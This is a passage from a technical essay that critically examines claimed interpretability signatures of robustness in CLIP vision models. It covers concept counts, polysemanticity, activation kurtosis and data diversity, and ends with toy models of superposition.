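For the models trained on OpenAI's and the LAION data, effective robustness and the number of unique concepts both fall gradually as α rises. For the models trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, effective robustness rises at first, peaks at α = 0.4 and then declines, and the number of unique concepts starts to fall substantially only after about the same point. This is the best evidence that the two quantities are connected, because each model's backbone and original training data stay the same as α changes, and the curves match even where their shape is unusual.

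Still, only the distance the weights have moved varies along each path. Any property that fine-tuning changes steadily would follow effective robustness in the same way, even if it had nothing to do with robustness. Activation kurtosis, a measure of outlier features, also follows effective robustness.

The number of concepts a model encodes also doesn't follow its accuracy on the shifted images, such as drawings or photos from odd camera angles. In the OpenAI and LAION models, many intermediate mixtures label these images more accurately than either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model, although they encode fewer concepts than the zero-shot model. In the YFCC-15M and CC-12M models, accuracy on the shifted images is highest after full fine-tuning, when the models encode fewer concepts than at the start. In both cases, effective robustness still falls because ImageNet accuracy rises.

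### The control group of 2024

All the zero-shot models of 2023 are more robust than the ImageNet-only networks, and they also learned from captions instead of class labels. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether the extra concepts are associated with robustness or with learning from captions. Finding out requires models that learned from captions but aren't robust.

Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP*, the revised version of the study, added three such models. Fang and colleagues had trained them for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), using ImageNet-Captions, a version of ImageNet whose photographs come with text from the web. All three have a ResNet50 image encoder and went through ordinary CLIP training, but they have no effective robustness. They differ only in the text that accompanied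 the photographs:

- For ImageNet-Captions-t, the text was the title that the photograph had on the web.
- For ImageNet-Captions-td, it was the title and the description.
- For ImageNet-Captions-tdt, it was the title, the description and the tags.

The revised study covers 39 models: these three, 16 robust zero-shot models, the fine-tuned versions of those 16, and four ImageNet-only networks. Some of the added models use a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14, which the researchers couldn't train successfully on ImageNet alone.

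The models trained on titles, and on titles with descriptions, encode a relatively high number of unique concepts, as many as some of the robust models. The model whose text included tags encodes barely more than the ImageNet-only ResNet50. Crabbé and colleagues therefore withdrew the signature, writing in their new summary that a larger number of encoded concepts "is not an indication of robustness". They report the same conclusion with average precision cut-offs of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95 instead of 0.9.

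Two or three models are enough for this purpose, since one clear counterexample rules out a signature. The control group is too small to show how often models without robustness have high counts, and because all its members have the same backbone, it gives no information about vision transformers. The control group also does not change the results along the Wise-FT paths. The revised version still describes the count as a good proxy for how the effective robustness of *a given model* changes between its zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, although the count failed as a way to compare different models.

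### Do the extra concepts come from captions?

Crabbé and colleagues propose that the extra concepts come from language supervision rather than robustness. An ImageNet label gives only the class of a photograph, such as "tabby cat". A caption might also mention the sofa, the striped cushion and the garden behind the window, in which case training encourages the image encoder to represent all of these.

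The two control models with high counts fit the proposal well, since they were trained on ImageNet photographs and differ from the ImageNet-only network mainly because their training included captions. The drop after fine-tuning also fits, because fine-tuning replaces captions with labels.

The result with tags is harder to explain. That model's text added tags to the same titles and descriptions, so one would expect at least as many concepts. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that tags may be less diverse than other text, and conclude that the type and diversity of the text seem to influence the number of concepts more than robustness does. Their suggestion about tags is plausible, but they made it after seeing the result, and it rests on one model.

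Training on tags could also change the count through the text encoder, because the directions tested in a zero-shot model depend on it. For OpenAI's ResNets, switching from singular vectors to neurons changed the zero-shot count by 100 concepts or more. Repeating the count along the neurons of the three control models would show whether their counts differ because of their image encoders.

NoCLIP, a ViT-B/16 that learned without captions, provides another test. Fang and co-workers first trained it on the images of YFCC-15M with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. They then fine-tuned the model on the YFCC-15M images to which they could assign ImageNet class labels.

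NoCLIP labels 35% of ImageNet test images correctly and has an effective robustness of 4 points. It encodes 621 unique concepts. Crabbé and colleagues (2023) called this number "fairly high" and took it as a sign that their findings might extend to models trained on images alone. But the ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 encodes 635 concepts and isn't robust. NoCLIP's count is also low for its architecture.

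NoCLIP fits the later explanation better. In the 2023 version, the two ViT-B/16 networks with no contrastive training on captions encode 621 and 635 concepts, while the four zero-shot CLIP models with that backbone encode between 672 and 733. If the number of concepts rose with robustness, NoCLIP should encode somewhat more than the ImageNet-only network, but it encodes slightly fewer. But the gap between 635 and 672 is small, and the networks also differ in how much data they were trained on. NoCLIP has only 4 points of robustness, so we shouldn't expect a large effect on the count.

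The revised study also examines CoCa, a robust model similar to CLIP that learns both to match images to captions and to write captions. Crabbé and colleagues use it to confirm that outlier features appear in robust models other than CLIP. Because CoCa is robust and also learned from captions, it can't help determine whether robustness or caption training explains the number of concepts.

A cleaner experiment would keep the images fixed and vary only the text. Crabbé and colleagues suggest having a modern multimodal model write several kinds of caption for the same photographs and training a CLIP model on each. If richer captions raised the concept count but left effective robustness unchanged, the case for language supervision would be much stronger than it is with three models.

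### Concepts per direction

Crabbé and colleagues published the average number of concepts per direction, their proxy for polysemanticity, for the 12 robust zero-shot models of 2023 and for the three control models.

The last column below gives the average number of directions per encoded concept. It is not in the study but was calculated from the two published counts and the number of dimensions in the layer, which is 1,024 for ResNet50 and 512 for the other three backbones. For the control models, the column gives the lowest possible value, which assumes that they encode all 1,197 concepts in Broden.

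| Backbone | Training data | Concepts per direction | Directions per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | OpenAI | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNet50 | CC-12M | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| ResNet50 | YFCC-15M | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| ResNet50 (not robust) | ImageNet-Captions-tdt | 4.5 | at least 3.8 |
| ResNet50 (not robust) | ImageNet-Captions-t | 10.5 | at least 9.0 |
| ResNet50 (not robust) | ImageNet-Captions-td | 10.5 | at least 9.0 |
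| ResNet101 | OpenAI | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ResNet101 | YFCC-15M | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 14.5 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 14.1 | 10.5 |

Crabbé and colleagues describe the robust models as highly polysemantic, typically with more than ten concepts per direction. This is true of the seven vision transformers, but all five robust ResNets have fewer than eight.

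The six ResNet50 models make the fairest comparison, because their layers have the same number of dimensions. The two with the most concepts per direction aren't robust at all. OpenAI's has the fewest, and its effective robustness is 21 points. In 2023, Crabbé and colleagues asked whether robustness and polysemanticity can each occur without the other, since every highly robust model they had tested seemed polysemantic. The two non-robust models show that a model can be highly polysemantic by this measure without being robust. OpenAI's ResNet50 comes closest to the opposite case, a robust model with few concepts per direction, but it still averages three, so it isn't monosemantic.

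The most serious gap in the evidence is that the table has no fine-tuned or ImageNet-only networks. The claim that robust models are *more* polysemantic needs a comparison with ordinary ones, and the study doesn't make one on this measure. The unique concept counts aren't enough to work out the missing values, which also depend on how many directions encode each concept. For example, the ImageNet-only ResNet50 encodes 418 concepts. If each appeared in six directions, as in OpenAI's model, it would have about 2.4 concepts per direction and look less polysemantic than OpenAI's model, which has 3.0. If each appeared in ten directions, as in the YFCC-15M model, it would have 4.1 and look more polysemantic than OpenAI's.

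### Why the pooled numbers mislead

Another question is whether, among the robust models, those with more concepts per direction have higher effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues didn't publish a correlation between the two, so the correlations and intervals here were calculated from the tables of the 2023 version, which contain both values for all 12 models. The last column gives a standard 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved the result.

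| Models | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robust zero-shot models | 12 | +0.58 | 0.01 to 0.87 |
| ResNets only | 5 | −0.91 | −0.99 to −0.14 |
| Vision transformers only | 7 | +0.34 | −0.56 to 0.87 |

Across all 12 models, the number of concepts per direction correlates positively with effective robustness. But the correlation is strongly negative among the ResNets and too weak to distinguish from zero among the vision transformers.

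The positive correlation over all models comes from the difference between the two types of backbone. The ResNets average 5.2 concepts per direction and the vision transformers 13.3, and this difference accounts for about 84% of the variance in the measure. The vision transformers also have higher effective robustness on average, so a line fitted to all the models slopes upwards regardless of how the two measures are related within each type.

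The backbone has a large effect on concepts per direction, even with the same training data. OpenAI trained all four of its models on the same set, but the two ResNets have 3.0 and 3.5 concepts per direction, while the two vision transformers have 14.5 and 14.1.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 4.8 times as many concepts per direction as its ResNet50, partly because its layer has 512 dimensions, half as many as ResNet50's. With half the dimensions, the same number of matches between concepts and directions gives twice the average. The rest of the difference arises because ViT-B/16 encodes 1.4 times as many unique concepts, and each appears in 1.7 times as many directions. The number of dimensions isn't the whole explanation, since ResNet101 also has 512 and still has a low average.

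Effective robustness follows a different pattern, but the choice of models makes that pattern hard to separate from the effect of the backbone. Three of the five ResNets were trained on YFCC-15M or CC-12M, the two small datasets, while none of the seven vision transformers were. The vision transformers' advantage in robustness may therefore come partly from their data and partly from their architecture. Neither explanation would imply that the number of concepts per direction affects robustness.

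The negative correlation among the ResNets is just as suspect. OpenAI's two models have few concepts per direction and high robustness, while the three trained on small public sets have more concepts and less robustness, so the correlation is effectively a comparison of two groups. Any other property that distinguishes OpenAI's models from the rest would give a similar correlation. The intervals also assume that the models are independent, but many share a training set or a backbone, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

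The published data give no good evidence that, among models of the same type, those with more concepts per direction are more robust. The few available ResNet cases suggest the opposite. A proper test would require training many models with the same backbone on datasets of different size and diversity, and including some models that aren't robust.

### The directions that matter most to the classifier

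Crabbé and colleagues found the most important direction in each model by scoring every singular vector. The score is the vector's singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, multiplied by the average absolute cosine similarity between the vector and the activations of the ImageNet test images. A direction scores high if the classifier gives it a large weight and the activations of typical images have a large component along it.

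In most of the robust zero-shot models, the concepts that score best on the top direction are textures and patterns. These include "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" in OpenAI's vision transformers, "knitted" and "chequered" in OpenAI's ResNet50, and "polka dotted" and "lined" in the ResNet50 trained on YFCC-15M. After fine-tuning, the best-scoring concepts of OpenAI's models are specific places: a martial arts gym for ViT-B/16, a tennis court for ViT-B/32, a mountain pass for ResNet50 and a flight of stairs for ResNet101. One exception is the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, whose top direction already scores highest for places ("temple", "courtyard" and "cabana") in the zero-shot model.

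Several of the most polysemantic models do not have especially polysemantic top directions. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B has the highest average, 16.0 concepts per direction, but its top direction encodes no concept under the study's rule, because the best-scoring concept, "stained", has an average precision of 0.89. The ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp averages 14.1 concepts per direction, and its top direction also encodes none, with a best score of 0.84 for "jail cell". The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B averages 11.1 concepts per direction, but its top direction encodes two.

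The arbitrary sign of the singular vectors may hide some concepts in these directions, and a single direction is a small sample. Even so, the high averages must come mostly from other directions. If polysemanticity does affect how a model handles shifted images, one would look for the effect in the most important 20% of directions, because the classifier needs almost no others. Averaging over only those directions, in both robust and ordinary models, would give a more relevant figure than the one Crabbé and colleagues published.

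## What else could explain the robustness of these models?

The main rival explanation is training data. CLIP models learn from a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, and that alone might make them robust, whatever their units encode. Polysemanticity could still contribute to this effect, since data can only affect robustness through what a network learns. But experiments that vary the data narrow the possibilities, because an internal property that makes networks robust should be present in networks whose training data made them robust and absent from the others.

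*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports the most thorough experiments of this kind. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. They concluded that the kind of training images accounts for almost all of the robustness.

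### The same photographs with and without captions

Separating the effect of captions from that of images requires photographs that have both a caption and a class label. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the standard release doesn't include the text posted with them. Fang and colleagues took the web addresses from an older release and kept the Flickr photographs that belonged to the 1,000 classes and were in the standard training set. They then requested each photograph's title, description and tags from Flickr. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs.

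They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet50 image encoder on these photographs and their text. For comparison, they trained the same encoder, with a linear layer on top, on the same photographs and their class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, so captions gave no extra robustness when the images stayed the same.

We can check this with the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted for effective robustness. The table below covers four CLIP models, each with a ResNet50 encoder. The predictions come from that line, and the accuracies for ImageNet-Captions come from Fang and colleagues.

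| Training data | ImageNet | Predicted on shifts | Actual on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions, titles | 26.2% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles and descriptions | 27.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles, descriptions and tags | 31.5% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| YFCC-15M | 32% | 11% | 18% |

The last two models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, and both learned from Flickr photographs with Flickr text, but the YFCC-15M model labels nearly twice as many of the shifted images correctly. It had about 30 times as many training images, but size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without moving the model off the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) also reports that most networks well above the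 line had trained on much more data, but that some networks trained on more data had no effective robustness.

Half a million captions may be too few for language to help, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million image–caption pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Polysemanticity alone can't make up for a lack of varied images, since two of the caption models have no effective robustness even though they have more concepts per direction than any robust ResNet. Polysemanticity could still be necessary for robustness, or it could help only in networks trained on varied images.

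### Robustness without a text encoder

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting from data that produce robust CLIP models and removing the language. They searched the YFCC-15M captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the photographs that matched exactly one class, and discarded the captions. This left 1.7 million labelled photographs, spread very unevenly, with a single photograph in one class and 280,351 in another. NoCLIP, which was trained on the YFCC-15M images and then on these labels, reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the YFCC-15M captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

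NoCLIP used language indirectly, because its labels came from captions, but it had no text encoder and got no training signal from the rest of the caption. The close match therefore supports Fang and colleagues' view that captions help mainly by making varied images easy to collect, since nobody has to label them.

NoCLIP's own effective robustness, which Crabbé and colleagues calculate as 4 points, is weaker evidence. Fang and colleagues found that some text prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only as much as mixing its answers with random guesses would. For example, the ImageNet-only ResNet50 gets 70% on ImageNet and 30% on the shifts. Replacing its answers with random guesses on half the images lowers these accuracies to about 35% and 15%. The line predicts 12% on the shifts for a network with 35% on ImageNet, so the diluted classifier gains about 3 points of effective robustness.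 Diluting the ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 to 35% accuracy in the same way gives about 6 points.

A few points of effective robustness are therefore weak evidence in a network with low ImageNet accuracy. The YFCC-15M result in the table is stronger evidence, because that model gets 18% on the shifts, while diluting the ImageNet-only ResNet50 to 32% on ImageNet would leave it with about 14%.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the contrastive loss as an explanation by testing networks trained on ImageNet photographs with several contrastive methods and no text. These networks had little or no effective robustness.

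One survey of published models suggests the opposite. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), an anonymous workshop draft, counts a model as robust if it gets at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Among more than 200 models, only three met this standard for natural shifts: BASIC, ALIGN and OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. All three had learned from captions, so the draft lists training on images and text among the conditions for robustness. But all three had also learned from at least 400 million images, so the survey can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of dataset size.

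The survey also disadvantages models trained without captions, because they need labelled examples before they can classify anything, and researchers usually take these from ImageNet. Training on ImageNet lowers effective robustness even in CLIP models. NoCLIP avoids this problem because its labels came from YFCC-15M.

### Which data make a model robust?

"Diverse data" is a vague explanation, and Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) show in *Quality Not Quantity* that it can be misleading. They trained CLIP models with ResNet50 encoders on six public sources: YFCC-15M, CC-12M, 15 million pairs from LAION, 15 million from the stock-photo site Shutterstock, 12 million from Reddit (RedCaps), and 5 million from Wikipedia.

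No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock did much better than the rest. On ImageNet-V2, the closest copy of ImageNet, models trained on all six sources followed the same line.

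Nguyen and colleagues then mixed the sources. The robustness of a model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs also gave intermediate robustness. Mixing made the training images more varied, but the resulting models were less robust than the one trained on the better source alone.

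These results limit what any single measure of a network's units could predict. Suppose one model does better on sketches and another on household objects. A single number for each model, such as concepts per direction, ranks the models the same way for both test sets, so it can't predict both results. It could at most predict robustness averaged over shifts, and that average depends on which shifts the researchers include.

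Mixed datasets would also be a good way to test whether the number of encoded concepts rises with robustness. If a model trained on the YFCC–LAION mixture encoded more concepts than either single-source model without being more robust than both, the two would not always rise together, even among models that all learned from captions.

### The choice of reference distribution

Effective robustness takes ImageNet accuracy as its reference, although ImageNet is itself slightly unfamiliar to a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M.

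Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested how measured robustness changes when YFCC replaces ImageNet as the reference. They built a test set from YFCC-15M by matching captions to ImageNet class names, then compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 for the shifted images. The YFCC models were mostly above the line of the ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, as in earlier work, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was YFCC accuracy.

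The reason is that each group has a lower score on the other group's test set. A low reference score leads to a low prediction for the shifted images, which the model then beats. Shi, Carlini and colleagues therefore predict accuracy from both references at once:

logit(predicted accuracy) = *w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*

where *x* is accuracy on the ImageNet test set, *y* is accuracy on the YFCC test set, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* come from fitting the formula to many models. Effective robustness is then the actual accuracy on the shifted images minus this prediction.

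Shi, Carlini and colleagues tried the same correction on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Networks trained on ImageNet had 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2, a shifted version, when judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 with both references. They report that the gains of CLIP-like models also shrink with two references.

So part of CLIP's effective robustness comes from the choice of reference, and we don't need any property of its units to explain that part. But the choice of reference can't explain all of it. OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/16 gets 68% on ImageNet and has 31 points of effective robustness, which works out at about 60% accuracy on the shifted images. The ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 gets 80% on ImageNet but only about 41% on the shifted images. The CLIP model's 19-point lead is a difference in raw accuracy, so it doesn't depend on any reference.

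The two-reference method is also hard to apply to OpenAI's models, because it needs a test set drawn from their unreleased training data. The YFCC test set's labels come from captions, so it may favour models that learned from similar captions.

CLIP remained strongly robust after researchers removed pictures very like the test images from its training set, according to earlier work that Wen, Zhao and colleagues cite in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* So CLIP had learned something more general than the test images, and having seen similar pictures during training doesn't fully explain its remaining advantage.

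### What captions do to the concept count

These experiments fit well with Crabbé and colleagues' hypothesis that the extra concepts come from captions. Captions would explain why the models trained on titles, with or without descriptions, have many concepts, and the narrow range of ImageNet photographs would explain why those models aren't robust.

The model trained with tags may have a low count because tags often name the photograph's ImageNet class, which is a more specific explanation than the lack of diversity that Crabbé and colleagues suggested. Fang and colleagues report that the class name appears in 74% of the sets of tags, compared with 52% of the titles and 29% of the descriptions. At least one of the three names the class for 94% of the photographs. For example, a photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and tags that include "phone" and "telephone".

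If nearly every caption names the class, recognising the class is often enough to match a photograph to its caption, so the encoder gains less from representing anything else in the picture. Training on tags would then resemble training on labels. This would explain the low concept count, but, like the suggestion about diversity, it is an explanation after the fact.

Researchers could also test this explanation with a CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained on the same 463,622 photographs, using captions that contained only the class name, in the form "a photo of a payphone". If naming the class lowers the count, this model should encode about as few concepts as a network trained on labels. The best network for that comparison is the one they trained with labels on those photographs. Crabbé and colleagues compared the caption models with a network trained on all of ImageNet, so the number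 of images differed as well as the text.

The evidence doesn't fit a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which richer text always means more concepts. The concept count was lowest for the full text in ImageNet-Captions, which combines titles, descriptions and tags. Wen and colleagues treat this as the dataset's most descriptive text, and they found that more descriptive text made CLIP's accuracy depend less on how common each class was in training. Their result concerns robustness to uneven training data rather than to shifted test images, but it suggests that the full text did improve what the model learned.

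NoCLIP provides little evidence for or against the role of captions, because it encodes about as many concepts as the ImageNet-only network with the same backbone.

### Outlier features

In their revision, Crabbé and colleagues kept outlier features (activations far larger than the average) as an indicator of robustness. They detect them with activation kurtosis. For an image with activations *h*₁ to *h*_d, this is

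kurtosis = (1/*d*) × Σᵢ [(*h*ᵢ − μ) / σ]⁴

where μ is the mean of the *d* activations and σ is their standard deviation. They average the result over the ImageNet test images.

Kurtosis raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power, which makes it very sensitive to a few extreme values. Activations that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If 511 of a layer's 512 activations follow a bell curve around zero and the last is 18 times their standard deviation, the kurtosis is about 80, and the outlier contributes nearly all of it.

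The next table shows the kurtosis for each model of 2023, with its effective robustness in points in brackets.

| Backbone | CLIP training data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | OpenAI | 73.6 (21) | 4.6 (8) | 2.9 (under 1) |
| ResNet50 | YFCC-15M | 8.0 (7) | 3.9 (1) | 2.9 (under 1) |
| ResNet50 | CC-12M | 8.2 (14) | 4.0 (7) | 2.9 (under 1) |
| ResNet101 | OpenAI | 32.1 (24) | 3.4 (11) | 2.9 (under 1) |
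| ResNet101 | YFCC-15M | 7.3 (9) | 3.5 (3) | 2.9 (under 1) |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 81.0 (31) | 3.4 (14) | 4.2 (2) |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 10.9 (24) | 3.4 (13) | 4.2 (2) |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 25.2 (26) | 3.7 (12) | 4.2 (2) |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 24.3 (27) | 3.1 (15) | 4.2 (2) |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 74.6 (24) | 3.1 (10) | 3.9 (1) |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 19.5 (24) | 3.1 (13) | 3.9 (1) |
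| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 12.1 (27) | 3.2 (12) | 3.9 (1) |

Every zero-shot model has a kurtosis above 7, and every other model has one below 5. A single cut-off on kurtosis therefore separates the groups, which wasn't possible with the concept count.

But kurtosis distinguishes zero-shot models, not robust ones, from the rest. Nine of the fine-tuned models keep between 8 and 15 points of effective robustness, with a kurtosis between 3.1 and 4.6. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp has 15 points and a kurtosis of 3.1, while the zero-shot ResNet50 trained on YFCC-15M has only 7 points but a kurtosis of 8.0. All seven fine-tuned vision transformers have a lower kurtosis than the ImageNet-only network with the same backbone, although they are much more robust. An engineer who used kurtosis to test for robustness would wrongly reject them. NoCLIP, with a kurtosis of 3.4, would also fail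 the test.

Higher kurtosis also does not mean more robustness among the zero-shot models. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has six times the kurtosis of the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B but slightly less effective robustness.

Kurtosis can't cause robustness in this layer either, for the same reason that the number of concepts per neuron can't. A random rotation of the activation space would spread the outlier over all the neurons and bring the kurtosis down to about 3, but it needn't change any class score.

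Crabbé and colleagues also give a version of the indicator that is unaffected by rotation. They call a direction privileged if its importance to the classifier is far above average, using the score based on singular values and typical activations. Most zero-shot models have one strongly privileged direction, the fine-tuned models have a weaker one, and the ImageNet-only networks have none. This pattern matches the order of the models' effective robustness better than kurtosis does. NoCLIP has privileged directions too. The two ResNets trained on YFCC-15M are exceptions, because their privileged direction becomes stronger after fine-tuning while their effective robustness falls from 7 points to 1 and from 9 points to 3.

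In 2023, Crabbé and colleagues thought it significant that they could remove the least important 80% of a zero-shot model's directions without much loss of accuracy or robustness. They report in their revision that this works equally well for fine-tuned and ImageNet-only networks, so it isn't a sign of robustness. The networks differ only when fewer than 20% of the directions remain, when the ImageNet accuracy of the ImageNet-only networks falls much faster.

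Nobody knows why outlier features appear. Researchers who studied them in language models suspected that Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, causes them. Adam can't be the whole reason here, since Crabbé and colleagues trained their ImageNet-only ResNets with a variant of it and found no outlier features.

Fine-tuning also changes other properties. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models tend to classify by shape, and that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens this tendency. A preference for shape plausibly helps models classify sketches, which keep an object's outline but lose most of its texture. However, Crabbé and colleagues found textures in the top directions of most zero-shot models, which seems at odds with this preference. The labelled concept that best fits a direction evidently doesn't show which cues determine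 the model's answers.

### Sharing features across classes

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2024), Xue and colleagues offer a theory of how training on images and text could make models robust. They identify two mechanisms, analyse them mathematically, and test them on synthetic data and on CLIP models trained on captioned photographs.

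One possible explanation is intra-class contrasting. Two photographs of cows have the same ImageNet label, so training on labels does not train a network to tell them apart. In CLIP training they have different captions, so the encoder has to distinguish them. According to Xue and colleagues, this allows the model to learn features that vary a lot from image to image.

The other is inter-class feature sharing, in which details that captions mention for one class help the model learn other classes. Suppose nearly every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass. A network trained on labels may treat grass as part of being a cow, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. If captions of dogs and picnics also mention grass, the encoder can learn grass as a separate property and rely more on the animal itself.

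Fang and colleagues found that training with Flickr captions doesn't make models more robust than training on the same ImageNet photographs without captions. This seems to conflict with the theory's prediction that rich captions improve robustness, but Flickr captions often describe little of what is in the picture. The description of the payphone photograph begins "I might have a thing with telephones", which wouldn't help an encoder to separate the phone from its surroundings. Captions that list the objects, colours and background might still improve robustness, and training on such captions for the same photographs would test the theory directly.

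A unit can respond to a feature shared by many classes and still be monosemantic. For example, a unit that responds to grass in pictures of cows, dogs and picnics responds to only one concept. It would be polysemantic if it also responded to pianos. Measures that treat each class as a concept, such as class selectivity, don't distinguish between these two cases.

Concept probing does better, but it counts related labels separately, so a shared grass direction might pass the test for both "grass" and outdoor scenes that usually contain grass. A model with more shared features like this could have more concepts per direction without having more polysemantic units.

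Sharing might reduce the need for superposition. If cows, dogs and picnics each had their own feature for the grass around them, the layer would have to represent three features instead of one. Sharing leaves fewer features to represent, so fewer of their directions would have to overlap. If CLIP's robustness depends on this kind of sharing, reducing the overlap between unrelated features needn't make the model less robust.

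## What do toy models of superposition predict when the data change?

Toy models of superposition, which are networks small enough to analyse completely, predict two opposite effects on robustness. A layer that stores features in superposition holds more of them, which helps if the new pictures contain features that the layer would otherwise have dropped. But features that share a dimension interfere when they occur together, and new pictures may combine them more often than the training pictures did. Researchers can measure how much this overlap helps or harms a toy model because they choose its features. They can't measure it directly in CLIP because nobody has a complete list of the features it represents.

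### How sparse features come to share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of numbers through a narrow layer and rebuild it on the other side. Each number *x*ᵢ is one feature. It is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

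where *h* is the narrow layer and *x*′ is the rebuilt list. Each column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. To read a feature back, the network measures *h* along the same direction and adds a constant from *b*. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

summed over features and inputs, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. A feature with high importance stands for something the task depends on, such as floppy ears in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

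Elhage and colleagues gave one of these networks five features and a two-dimensional layer. When the features were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, a network never does this. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a simplified loss for the purely linear version:

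Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The right-hand sum, over all pairs of different features, grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the benefit of storing an extra feature never exceeds the error from the overlap. With a ReLU, some of the overlap adds no error. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the other's output is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to the correct value, zero. A slightly negative *b* lets the ReLU remove small positive errors too.

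This works only when few features are active at once. With five independent features, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity and on 81% at 50% sparsity.

These errors can be large in the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1, *b* is zero, and features 1 and 3 are fully active while feature 2, which lies between them, is absent, then the readings are 0.19 for each active feature and 0.62 for the absent one. A later layer that relied on these readings would respond to the absent feature and miss the two that are in the picture.

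### Capacity

A layer has a limited number of dimensions to divide among its features. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure each feature's share by its capacity:

*C*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has ½, and each feature in the pentagon has ⅖. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so a feature can gain capacity in a full layer only if others lose some.

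As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, the best division gives the most important features a whole dimension each and the least important none. Features in between may share dimensions, but only if their values have a kurtosis above 3. Crabbé and colleagues computed kurtosis across a layer's activations, but here it is computed for one feature's values across inputs. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 equally often when active, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/*p* if it is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, so its kurtosis is above 3 if it is active on fewer than a third of them. The result holds for independent features and a simpler, quadratic loss, so the threshold of 3 needn't apply to other networks.

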